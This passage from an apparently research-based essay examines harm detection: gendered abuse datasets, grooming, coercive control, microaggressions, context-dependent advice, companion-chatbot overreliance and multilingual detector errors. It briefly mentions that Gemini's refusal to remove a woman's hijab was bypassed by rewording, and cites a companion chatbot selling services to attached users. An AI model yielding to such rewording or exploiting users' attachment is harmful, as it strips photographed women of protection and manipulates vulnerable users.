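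A public competition on the data produced weaker results. *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection* (Vaidya, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) reports that nine teams registered and two submitted systems, which had F1 scores of 61.6 and 22.8 for gendered abuse. Arora and colleagues' results with XLM-T suggest that better models were already available, so these scores reflect the quality of the two entries more than the difficulty of the task.

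The winning team's own tests had looked much better. Vetagiri, Kalita and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Silence*, got scores between 70 and 79 on training posts they had held back. When they added larger collections of general hate speech and abuse, this rose to between 78 and 84, but the official score fell to 57.2. The held-back Hindi and Tamil posts now came mostly from the added collections, so the team was largely testing its system on a different kind of abuse. More data on general abuse apparently didn't help the system recognise what Uli's annotators meant by gendered abuse. (It is also unclear which kind they were predicting, because Vaidya and colleagues describe the target as directed abuse and Vetagiri and colleagues describe it as undirected.)

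Uli provides stronger evidence that the target matters than that any detector understands norms about honour or dress. It contains only text, although interviewees said that much of the abuse came as images and videos. Arora and colleagues also don't report how many abusive posts lacked explicit language. That number would show more directly how much a detector of rude wording would miss.

### Does protecting someone from a norm endorse it?

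A platform that bans exposing unveiled women can seem to accept that a woman's hair is shameful. Women in Iran have posted photos of themselves without headscarves to protest against compulsory veiling. A classifier that learned to treat photos of unveiled women as violations would remove those posts, and officials or male relatives could report them under a rule meant to protect the women. A filter that flagged Dalit surnames would treat the names as insults and hide people who use theirs with pride. One argument is therefore that platforms should not enforce an unjust norm, even with good intentions, because enforcement gives it more authority.

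The opposing view is that people in danger can't wait for the norm to change. A platform can remove a photo to prevent an attack without sharing the attacker's views on women's hair, just as police can conceal an informant's name without endorsing the gang's views on informers. Ignoring the norm also takes a side, because nudity rules express their own norm about which parts of the body are private. A chatbot that refuses to edit a woman's dress out of a photo but agrees to remove her hijab applies that norm to women who have a stricter one.

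I don't think either side has to give up much if the rule protects the person's own choice.

The protest photo stays up because the woman posted it herself. Odoul's post breaks the rule, whatever one thinks of the hijab, because the woman in the picture did not consent to her "liberty". Gemini's first refusal was also based on consent, but rewording the request was enough to get around it.

Social norms still matter when a photo is edited without consent. Hardly anyone would mind if someone edited a sunhat out of their photo without asking. A moderator has to know what a hijab means to the woman wearing it to understand why removing it is serious, and what her relatives might do to know how urgent the case is.

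In practice, it can be hard to find out what the woman in the photo wants. Her brother may claim to be complaining on her behalf when she is happy with the photo. Waiting to hear from her guards against that, but if she does object, the photo keeps spreading in the meantime. People also can't have an absolute veto over photos of themselves, or a minister could suppress a news photo of a meeting.

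Moderators also need someone to explain the norm to them, and the people who enforce it will describe it differently from the people it harms. Arora and colleagues relied on the people it harms, which makes it less likely that a rule written to protect women will be used to police them. But their annotators were mostly activists from big cities, and even they often disagreed about which posts were abusive.

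## When does harm depend on who is speaking to whom?

Relational harms depend on who is speaking to whom, and on their history and relative power. The same words would be harmless between two other people. A compliment from a classmate is ordinary, but an adult stranger can use the same compliment to win a child's trust. Diet advice that suits a healthy runner can endanger somebody who has just finished treatment for anorexia. A detector that receives only the message lacks this information about the people involved, so the missing-fact limit applies. Some relational harms also build up over weeks of conversation, so no single message accounts for much of the damage.

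### Grooming

In online grooming, an adult uses messages to draw a child into sexual activity. *Understanding Grooming Discourse in Computer-Mediated Environments* (Lorenzo-Dus, Izura and Pérez-Tattam, 2016) analysed 24 chat logs in which men wrote to adult volunteers posing as children. The Perverted Justice Foundation, an American group that tries to catch groomers, publishes such logs once a court has convicted the man.

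Their model has a phase of first contact, a phase of requests to meet offline, and a more complex phase called entrapment. Entrapment consists of four processes:

- Deceptive trust development: the groomer pays compliments, makes small talk, swaps personal details and asks about hobbies and relationships.
- Isolation: he separates the child from family and friends, physically or emotionally, and asks for secrecy.
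- Compliance testing: he finds out how far the child will go along with him. He may seem to leave a decision to the child ("just an idea, up to you"), sound cautious himself, or dare the child not to back out.
- Sexual gratification: he introduces sexual topics and presents sex with an adult as something good for the child.

Some earlier models put these steps in a fixed order, with friendship first and sex much later. Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues found that the steps overlap, and that groomers test compliance from the start. Trust-building was the most common process. Groomers who did more trust-building also did more to isolate the child (correlation 0.56) and made more requests to meet (0.53).

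As Sabadin and colleagues point out, a keyword list would not catch praise, small talk or questions about a child's day. But groomers also use openly sexual language, which was one of the most common strategies in the logs. The seven men who used it most were 27 on average and did less to build trust than the seven who used it least, who were 41 on average and relied more on personal details and shared activities. A filter for sexual language would probably catch the younger men sooner, although these groups are very small.

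The groomers in the logs may also be more explicit than groomers in general. The volunteers worked with the police only if a conversation turned sexual, so the archive leaves out any groomer who kept his language innocent. Real children might have answered differently from the adult volunteers.

Lorenzo-Dus and Kinzel (2019) later drew on the same archive in *'so is your mom as cute as you?'*, but used about 3.3 million words by more than 600 convicted offenders. They concluded that a popular word-counting program was poorly suited to the offenders' language, partly because it takes words out of context.

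### Coercive control and power

Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour by which one person restricts another's freedom, for example by monitoring their movements, money and friendships. "Text me when you get there" is usually considerate, but it becomes controlling if a partner sends it every hour and punishes late replies. A detector would need data on how often the partner sends the message and what happens if the other person ignores it. Even the couple's complete chat history might not show the punishment, which may happen at home.

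The detector would also have to identify who has power over whom. *The Shape of Power* (2026) compared how people and language models interpreted dialogues in several languages. The models came close to people on fairly obvious features, such as the speakers' gender and the type of relationship, but did much worse on implicit power. People also disagreed with each other about power, and some of that disagreement may reflect real differences in how they perceive it.

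Models take the relationship between speaker and listener into account when a prompt states it. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) found that models judged jokes by privileged speakers to marginalised listeners more strictly than jokes in the other direction. The difference was greater in professional hierarchies and smaller between friends. The title calls this unfairness, but some of it may be good judgement, since an employee can't object to a manager's joke as easily as to a friend's.

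### Microaggressions and condescension

A microaggression is an everyday slight that conveys a hostile or negative attitude towards a marginalised group. "Where are you really from?" is a common example, though it may be friendly between two people comparing family histories. It is more hurtful from a colleague who has already heard the answer "Leeds", especially if other colleagues have asked it too.

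*RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models recognise such remarks, using about 1,100 prompts in each of 28 languages. Most came from RealToxicityPrompts and were adapted to the local culture by professional translators. For nearly every language, the team also collected 50 to 100 prompts that contain no profanity but could lead to an answer offensive to native speakers. In Thailand, for example, where the monarchy is a highly sensitive subject, even a question about what a monarch does could lead to such an answer.

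Annotators and ten language models, most of them small and all from 2024 or earlier, then rated the prompts for eight kinds of harm. Llama Guard matched the human ratings more often than any other language model, but it came second to last on weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. This can happen when one rating is very common. If people give 90 of 100 prompts the same rating, a model that always gives that rating will match them 90% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

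GPT-4 Turbo came closest to human judgments, but its average kappa was 0.22 below the 0.62 that the annotators reached with each other. The models recognised violence, sexual content and insults fairly well, but all of them did badly on microaggressions. They tended to use only the two ends of the three-point scale, so they overlooked remarks that could be harmful in context.

Newer models may well do better. But the prompts don't identify a speaker and a listener, so even the human ratings reflect how a remark usually comes across, not how it affected a particular person.

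Age can also affect whether a remark seems harmful. In *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for messages that young people in China find toxic and adults do not. They recruited 66 people aged 13 to 21, who contributed toxic messages they had received online. The three adult researchers kept only the messages that they themselves found harmless. The participants also read texts that adults had labelled harmless in public datasets, and marked the ones they considered toxic.

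Many of the messages are condescending rather than openly hostile. One reads, "Actually, everyone knows whether you've worked hard or not", which implies that the reader hasn't. The paper describes 5,092 messages that young people found toxic, but only 3,588 are labeled toxic in its analysis.

Li and colleagues report that young people were less likely to call a message toxic if it came from a friend or partner than if it came from a stranger. This is doubtful because the data contained no harmless messages from friends. All the harmless messages in the comparison came from public datasets, and the researchers had assumed that strangers wrote those.

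Their finding about severity is more convincing. Among messages they considered toxic, participants rated those from people they knew, especially family, as riskier. Li and colleagues suggest that young people expect support from these people, so a remark such as "I never thought you'd turn out like this" hurts more. Part of the difference could also arise because participants had actually received the messages from family, but had read many of the messages from "strangers" only for the study.

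Perspective classified only 44% of the messages correctly, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how five language models did with the message alone, and with details such as the reader's age and gender and who had sent it:

| Model | Accuracy, message only | Accuracy, with details |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-4 | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 54.0% | 65.8% |
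| Llama 3.1 | 49.5% | 57.2% |

The details helped every model recognise toxic messages, but also made some overestimate the risk. GLM-4 rated 275 medium-risk messages as high-risk with the details, up from 175 without them.

### Advice that is safe for one person and dangerous for another

An AI adviser's answer can also look harmless until a reader knows the question. *LifeTox* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone asking how to copy a key marked "do not duplicate" and being told that Walmart will copy a key for anyone.

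LifeTox was an early attempt to label harmful life advice on a large scale. It contains 87,510 questions and answers from two Reddit forums, one for ethical tips and one that accepts only unethical tips. Kim and colleagues labelled everything from the ethical forum safe and everything from the other unsafe. Swearing was uncommon in both, so it did little to distinguish them.

On a test set from the two forums, Perspective had an F1 score of 38, averaged over safe and unsafe advice, because it labelled nearly everything safe. GPT-3.5 scored 74, and a small model that Kim and colleagues trained on LifeTox scored 97. The 97 probably overstates how well the small model detects harm. The unethical forum had much longer questions and shorter answers than the other forum, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the forum. On other test sets, made up of AI answers, its average score was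 only 63.

LifeTox also mostly covers advice that would harm someone else, such as a tip for tricking a landlord into breaking a fake heirloom. But advice can harm the person who asked for it. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the safety of an answer depends on the asker's circumstances. In one example, a user asks how to get in shape for a big event, and a chatbot recommends eating a little less and exercising more. This is reasonable advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner with supportive friends, but risky for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia, has few friends and lives with a depressed mother.

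In the salary audits, the chatbot's answers varied between people in the same position. The problem here is that it gives the same answer to people in very different positions, and a counterfactual audit would find no bias.

Kempermann and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They wrote questions about health and personal finance, based on real Reddit posts, that anyone might ask.
2. They sent the questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without any information about the user.
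3. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented users of low, medium and high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable users had several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation.
4. OpenAI's o3 model rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for each invented user.

The answers were identical in both kinds of rating. Only the information that o3 received about the user changed:

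| Advice | Adviser | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Health | GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Finance | GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Finance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

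The rating fell by about two points for highly vulnerable users, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe", and rose slightly for users with few problems. A developer who tested the advice only for a generic user would therefore overestimate its safety for the people it could harm most.

Real users often say something about themselves, so the second experiment added one, three or five personal facts to each question and collected new answers. Professionals ranked the facts by importance for safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users per theme ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. With five facts, the rating for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user.

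It made no significant difference whose ranking determined the facts. This is less surprising given that the two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance. The rankings also reflect what people say they would disclose, which may differ from what they actually disclose. For example, someone with a history of anorexia might not mention it when asking about exercise.

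The main weakness is that no experts checked o3's ratings. A model given a list of hardships may rate almost any advice lower. Kempermann and colleagues are somewhat reassured by the similar pattern across three advisers and two subjects, but o3 rated all six combinations, so a bias in o3 could produce the same pattern. A drop in ratings is plausible, but its size of two points is much less certain. The test also allowed only one question and one answer, so the adviser could not ask about the user's health before recommending a diet.

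### Companion chatbots

People use companion chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. A single comforting reply may be appropriate. But if the chatbot encourages the user every night for months to rely on it and avoid other people, the user may become isolated, even though each reply seems kind.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in real conversations. They analysed 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were only role-play. They distinguished behaviours linked to overreliance, such as letting the chatbot judge whether one's feelings are justified, from harms, such as distress or loss of confidence. At least three people coded each conversation.

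At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in 9.8% of the users' messages. Five conversations contained 61% of those messages. Observable harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

The 63.2% doesn't mean that most of these users had a problem. The most widespread behaviour was treating the chatbot as a real companion, which included asking it for stories about its life as a spy. The clearest warning signs were rare. Users said only five times that they didn't need to talk to anyone else, and the coders found one case of a user compulsively returning to the chatbot.

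Some of the harm followed replies that no toxicity detector should flag. One woman said she felt guilty for not making more time for her chatbot after it expressed care and admiration for her. Another user expressed self-hatred after her chatbot suggested therapy, which she couldn't afford. The coders were supposed to exclude distress that came from a user's life outside the chat, but in cases like hers it is hard to separate that from distress caused by the chat.

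The study also can't show that overreliance causes harm. Its list of harms includes "dependency" and its list of behaviours includes "emotional dependence", so some of the overlap comes from the definitions. Lonely people may also be more likely to seek out a companion chatbot. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that stronger conclusions will need studies that follow users over time, and that a more defensible claim is that dependence may make unsafe advice more harmful, because the user trusts the adviser.

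Sometimes the harm comes from the absence of a message. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user described a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. An update could also change the chatbot personality that users knew. A detector that checks messages can't catch an outage, and it may miss a personality change if every new message is polite.

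Nguyen and colleagues tested whether three open-weight language models could detect the 14 overreliance behaviours. For 12 of the behaviours, at least one set-up reached an F1 score of 70 or more. None detected the other two, compulsive return and statements about not needing other people, but there were too few examples of these for a proper test.

The detectors would probably do worse on a real service. The models received up to five messages before and five after the one they were judging, and a live system wouldn't have the later ones. The behaviour was also present in one in five test examples, far more often than in ordinary conversations. Emotional dependence, for instance, appeared in about 1.4% of users' messages. If a detector caught 80% of such messages and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, 80% of its flags in the test would be correct. In 10,000 ordinary messages, it would flag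 112 correctly and 493 wrongly, so fewer than one in five flags would be correct.

### The privacy cost of context

Detecting grooming, as in the secrecy example, intrudes on children's private conversations. Safer advice also intrudes on privacy, because a chatbot might need information about a user's eating disorder before it recommends a diet. Chatbots that store earlier conversations can collect such facts gradually, without the user deciding to disclose them all at once.

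The benefit of added context is sometimes small. In Li and colleagues' tests, details about the reader and the message improved accuracy by between 1 and 12 percentage points. In Kempermann and colleagues' second experiment, five personal facts raised the safety rating for highly vulnerable users by about one point out of seven. One relevant fact, such as the user's anorexia, could matter far more than a long profile, but the system may be unable to identify which fact it needs.

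Companies can also use the same information against the user. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites a companion app whose chatbot in some cases sold services to people who had become attached to it, or collected their personal data. A system that can detect when a user is lonely and trusting could be used to offer help or to sell something at that moment.

Research on these harms also raises privacy concerns. Nguyen and colleagues ran their models on their own computers, so no conversation went to an outside company, and paraphrased the quotations they published. They relied on an earlier survey in which 167 of 303 users agreed to donate their chats. People with the most sensitive conversations may have been the least willing to share them, so the sample could miss some of the worst cases. Kempermann and colleagues also want researchers to have access to real conversations,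 through voluntary donations or European Union rules on large online platforms.

A user's consent doesn't cover everyone mentioned in the conversation. One man in Nguyen and colleagues' study told his chatbot about his wife's affair, and she had no say in whether he donated the chat. Monitoring can even become part of the abuse between two people. A controlling partner could install a tool that reads all of the other person's messages and say it is there to keep them safe.

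## Do detectors that miss abuse also silence harmless speech?

Many detectors both miss abuse and flag harmless speech, though the two errors don't always affect the same people. In October 2026 Sabadin and colleagues published tests of five open detectors in eleven languages. In most of these languages, each detector flagged many harmless sentences and missed some hateful ones. Sabadin and colleagues argue that both errors come from judging a text by its form instead of its function. That explains some failures well, but raters' prejudices, a badly set threshold or a poor grasp of a dialect can produce the same errors.

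### Dialect, drag and reclaimed slurs

The best-known evidence of over-flagging concerns African American English. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. Among tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, one classifier flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of White users. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06, but gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, a score of 0.95. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

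Some of this bias was already in the labels. Sap and colleagues paid people to rate the same 1,351 tweets with or without extra information about the dialect or the author's likely race. Without that information, raters judged that African American English tweets could offend someone 42.5% of the time. The figure fell to 33.1% when raters knew the dialect and 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's race. Some raters may have answered differently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

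*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) found a similar problem in Perspective's scores for tweets by prominent American drag queens. Many of their accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often use mock insults among themselves, which help LGBTQ people cope with real hostility. The comparison doesn't measure how much hate Perspective missed, because white nationalists also tweet about harmless things.

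Measuring both errors properly requires hateful and harmless sentences that look alike. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short English test sentences, mostly from templates such as "I hate [group]". They paired each harmless sentence with a hateful one that differed as little as possible. Five trained annotators labelled each sentence, and the researchers dropped any for which fewer than four chose the intended label.

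Two commercial tools failed the test in opposite ways. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each classified correctly:

| Type of sentence | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---:|---:|
| All hateful sentences | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless sentences | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Implicit hate | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Hate with a slur | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Friendly use of a reclaimed slur | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die" | 3.8 | 96.2 |

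Perspective's score for attacks on identity caught most hate but flagged about half of the harmless sentences. SiftNinja flagged very little, yet it did even worse than Perspective on reclaimed slurs. It seems to have reacted to slurs and not much else, so it would have blocked many people using a slur affectionately about their friends while allowing the statement that a group belongs in a zoo. This is probably the clearest example of one flaw causing a detector both to miss abuse and to block harmless speech.

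Over-flagging can also affect what language models learn to write. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used Perspective to remove toxic documents from a model's training text. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. The resulting model was worse at predicting all kinds of text, especially tweets in African American English and text about women and some ethnic minorities.

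Human raters and Perspective both rated the filtered models' text as less toxic. But after the strongest filtering, most of the outputs that Perspective still scored as very likely to be toxic were false positives. Of the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Filtering further to lower the score might have removed more harmless text about gay people without making the model any less abusive.

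### Five detectors in eleven languages

To measure both errors in eleven languages, Sabadin and colleagues used HateCheck for English and the larger *Multilingual HateCheck* for the other ten. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) built the larger set by asking native speakers with experience of hate speech research to adapt the English sentences instead of translating them word for word. The Arabic sentences are in Egyptian Arabic, and the Hindi ones are in Latin letters, as people often write Hindi online.

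The experiment had four steps:

1. For each language, Sabadin and colleagues selected between 138 and 145 sentences of implicit hate.
2. They selected between 882 and 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate. Some quote a hateful remark to condemn it, and others contain swearing, negated hate or simply the name of a group.
3. They ran five detectors on the sentences, using a sample of at least 418 harmless ones per language for the slower guard models.
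4. They compared the detectors with the native speakers who had labelled the same sentences when the test sets were made.

The simplest detector was HurtLex, a word list built semi-automatically by translating an Italian list. The next was an open toxicity classifier trained in fourteen languages. The other three were guard models: two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and PolyGuard, with 7 billion.

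The table shows the percentage of harmless sentences that each detector flagged and the percentage of implicit hate that it missed, in three of the languages:

| Detector | English: flagged | English: missed | Arabic: flagged | Arabic: missed | Hindi: flagged | Hindi: missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word list | 52.7 | 60.7 | 4.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 | 42.1 | 43.9 | 51.7 | 57.7 | 18.6 |
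| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3 | 15.0 | 43.4 | 49.7 | 22.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26.2 | 8.6 | 28.7 | 63.4 | 19.9 | 77.1 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7 | 0.7 | 69.0 | 15.9 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

In English, the word list did worse than guessing, flagging 52.7% of the harmless sentences but only 39.3% of the hateful ones. The test's design made this result likely, because the hateful sentences contain no offensive words and many of the harmless ones do. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a detector would be wrong on ordinary posts.

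When Sabadin and colleagues added some very common words they had first left out of the list, it missed less implicit hate in English (45.7%) but flagged more harmless sentences (70.2%). Most of the hate it caught contained words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of its false positives.

Sabadin and colleagues also used the AUC to measure how well each detector ranked the hateful sentences above the harmless ones. The native speakers gave only yes-or-no labels, so their figure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences they recognised and the share of harmless ones they labelled harmless. The two measures are the same for a detector that gives only yes-or-no labels, such as the word list.

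| | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Word list | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Across five detectors and eleven languages, the detector was reliably worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of 55 combinations, by between 6 and 55 percentage points. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the annotators had called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch, where the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

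The English comparison disadvantages the detectors because Röttger and colleagues removed the sentences that annotators disagreed about. They kept such sentences in the multilingual set because they believed that most of the disagreement came from annotators who hadn't followed the guidelines. But even without English, the detectors fell short in 46 of 50 combinations. The measure favors the detectors in another way, because the AUC reflects how well a detector ranks sentences across all thresholds, whereas a platform has to choose one threshold and accept the resulting errors.

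### Why Arabic and Hindi gained so little

The larger Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard were much better than the small Qwen3Guard in nine of the eleven languages, but hardly better in Arabic and no better in Hindi. The gap between the best and worst language therefore grew from 0.20 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.29 for the larger one and 0.33 for PolyGuard.

The improvement in the nine languages makes sense because larger models are generally better at interpreting language, and recognising implicit hate takes more interpretation than spotting a slur. It is less clear why larger size didn't help in Arabic and Hindi. Native speakers classified the sentences well, so they aren't unusually obscure. PolyGuard's training also covered both languages, so a complete lack of training data can't be the reason.

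A likely explanation is that the training text differed from the test sentences. Guard models' multilingual training data is largely machine-translated, which usually means standard Arabic and Hindi in Devanagari, whereas the test used Hindi in Latin letters and Egyptian Arabic. A bigger model's knowledge of Hindi doesn't help much if the model doesn't recognise the written words. Sabadin and colleagues did not test this explanation, but rerunning the models on the same Hindi sentences in Devanagari would be an easy check.

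The toxicity classifier was poor overall, but it beat all three guard models in Hindi, where it had its best AUC of any language (0.64). The guard models' poor results in Hindi therefore can't be entirely due to the sentences themselves.

The larger Qwen3Guard missed 63.4% of Arabic hate, compared with 49.7% for the small one, but it also flagged fewer harmless Arabic sentences. The difference was mostly that it flagged fewer sentences overall, though it was also slightly better at separating hateful sentences from harmless ones.

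### How Hindi can look fairly treated

All three guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language. The word list flagged none, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari and the test sentences aren't. But all four detectors also missed at least as much implicit hate in Hindi as in any other language. An auditor who looked only at false positives would not see these misses and would conclude that the detectors treated Hindi speakers best.

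A short calculation shows why. Let f be the share of harmless sentences that a detector flags and m the share of hateful sentences that it misses. A detector that can't tell the two kinds apart flags the same share of both. The share of hateful sentences it flags is 1 − m, so f = 1 − m, and therefore

f + m = 1

Changing the threshold then only trades missed abuse for false positives, or the reverse. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the miss rate and the false positive rate add up to 0.35 in English, 0.92 in Arabic and 0.97 in Hindi. In Hindi it flagged 22.9% of the hateful sentences and 19.9% of the harmless ones, so its false positive rate was low because it rarely flagged anything.

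An older model, which Röttger and colleagues had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets, made the opposite error on Hindi sentences from the same collection. It caught 85% of the implicit hate but also flagged 83% of the sentences that quoted hate to condemn it. Neither model could separate hateful sentences from harmless ones well. The older one would have removed many harmless posts by Hindi speakers, while the newer one would have given them little protection from hate.

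The toxicity classifier had a similar problem across languages. Its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 let through most harmless French sentences and flagged most harmless Portuguese ones. Among the eleven languages, those with more false positives tended to have fewer misses (rank correlation −0.73). The correlation was −0.91 for the word list, because the list contained many offensive words in some languages and few in others.

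### The gap that chance produces

Sabadin and colleagues want developers to report the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages as a main result. But some language will always score lowest, even when a detector serves them all equally well.

Suppose a detector has a true error rate of exactly 10% in each of ten languages, and an auditor tests it on 100 sentences in each. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

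√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. With ten values from a bell curve, the highest and lowest are on average about 3.08 standard deviations apart. The expected gap is therefore about 9.2 points, although the true gap is zero. The auditor might report error rates of 6% in the best language and 15% in the worst, and readers would probably take that for discrimination.

This is the same trap as in the audits of advice, where comparing more groups increased the difference between the highest and lowest figures. Larger tests reduce it only slowly, as Sabadin and colleagues' simulations show:

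| Languages compared | 100 sentences each | 200 sentences each | 400 sentences each | 800 sentences each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The bootstrap, a common way to compute confidence intervals, doesn't give reliable ones for this gap. It draws new samples from the existing data many times and recalculates the gap each time. The highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative, so the interval never included zero in the simulations, even when the true gap was zero. When the true gap was 10 points, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so only 64% to 76% of the time.

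A permutation test works better. The auditor shuffles the language labels thousands of times and calculates the gap between the best and worst language after each shuffle. The average of these gaps is the gap to expect if the detector works equally well in every language. Sentences from the same template have to stay together, because a detector that fails on one of them will probably fail on the others. Morla and colleagues used a similar randomisation test on hiring decisions.

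Sabadin and colleagues ran this test on their own results. All figures are in percentage points:

| Detector | Harmless flagged: gap | Expected by chance | Hate missed: gap | Expected by chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word list | 52.7 | 8.5 | 45.7 | 19.7 |
| Toxicity classifier | 22.6 | 10.1 | 35.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 11.2 | 11.6 | 68.6 | 23.5 |
| PolyGuard | 12.3 | 12.6 | 39.3 | 12.7 |

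For the two larger guard models, the gaps between languages in missed hate are far bigger than chance would produce, even without Hindi, while the gaps in over-flagging are about what chance would produce. So these models seem to protect some languages much less than others, but the evidence doesn't show that they silence harmless speech more in some languages than in others. Even their unusually low false-positive rates in Hindi could be due to chance.

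By the same calculation, if the error rate in other languages is 10%, an auditor needs about 200 sentences per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a language whose rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference. Missed abuse and wrongly flagged harmless speech have to be measured on separate sentences, so testing ten languages for both would take about 4,000 sentences to detect the larger difference and 16,000 to detect the smaller.

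Those figures assume that the sentences are independent. But the implicit hate in this experiment came from only about 20 templates per language, which made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large. Filling the same templates with more group names would not add much information.

### Do both errors have one cause?

Sabadin and colleagues claim that detectors miss abuse and silence harmless speech because they judge speech by its form. They separately claim that both errors tend to affect the same communities.

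The claim that detectors classify text largely by its form is well supported for simple detectors. The word list can only respond to words, and SiftNinja apparently behaved much like a word list. Sabadin and colleagues also conclude that all five detectors rely largely on form, because nearly all of them did worse than native speakers. That doesn't follow, because a detector that classified sentences by what they were used to do, but handled Egyptian Arabic poorly, would also do worse than a native speaker.

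The conclusion seems too strong for the better guard models in English. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged 91.4% of the implicit hate and only 26.2% of the harmless sentences that resembled hate. The hateful sentences contained no offensive words, so it could hardly have separated the two groups by detecting such words. It still made many mistakes, but its decisions clearly depended partly on meaning.

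A detector's errors may also come from its training data rather than the form of the sentences. Röttger and colleagues warn that HateCheck gives only indirect evidence about why a detector fails. They trained two copies of the same kind of model on different tweets, and the two had different weaknesses. One classified only 34.9% of the templated sentences about women correctly, compared with around 70% for every other group. The templates were identical apart from the name of the group, so the most likely cause is a shortage of suitable examples about women in that model's training data.

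The beliefs of the people who label the training examples also matter. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as racist. According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary, the same annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A detector trained on their labels could therefore silence Black users and also fail to protect them. This is some of the best evidence that both errors can fall on one community, but here the cause is the annotators' beliefs. Even a detector that could identify the function of language perfectly would learn those beliefs if it were trained on the same labels.

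There is little other direct evidence that the same communities suffer both errors. Most research on over-flagging concerns dialects of English, while most research on missed abuse concerns languages with little training data. For the word list and the toxicity classifier, the languages with the most false positives tended to have the fewest misses.

Sabadin and colleagues' main example of a double burden is PolyGuard in Arabic. It flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate there than in any language except Hindi. The evidence for the misses is convincing, but Arabic may have ranked first for over-flagging by luck, because PolyGuard's over-flagging varied between languages by no more than chance would produce.

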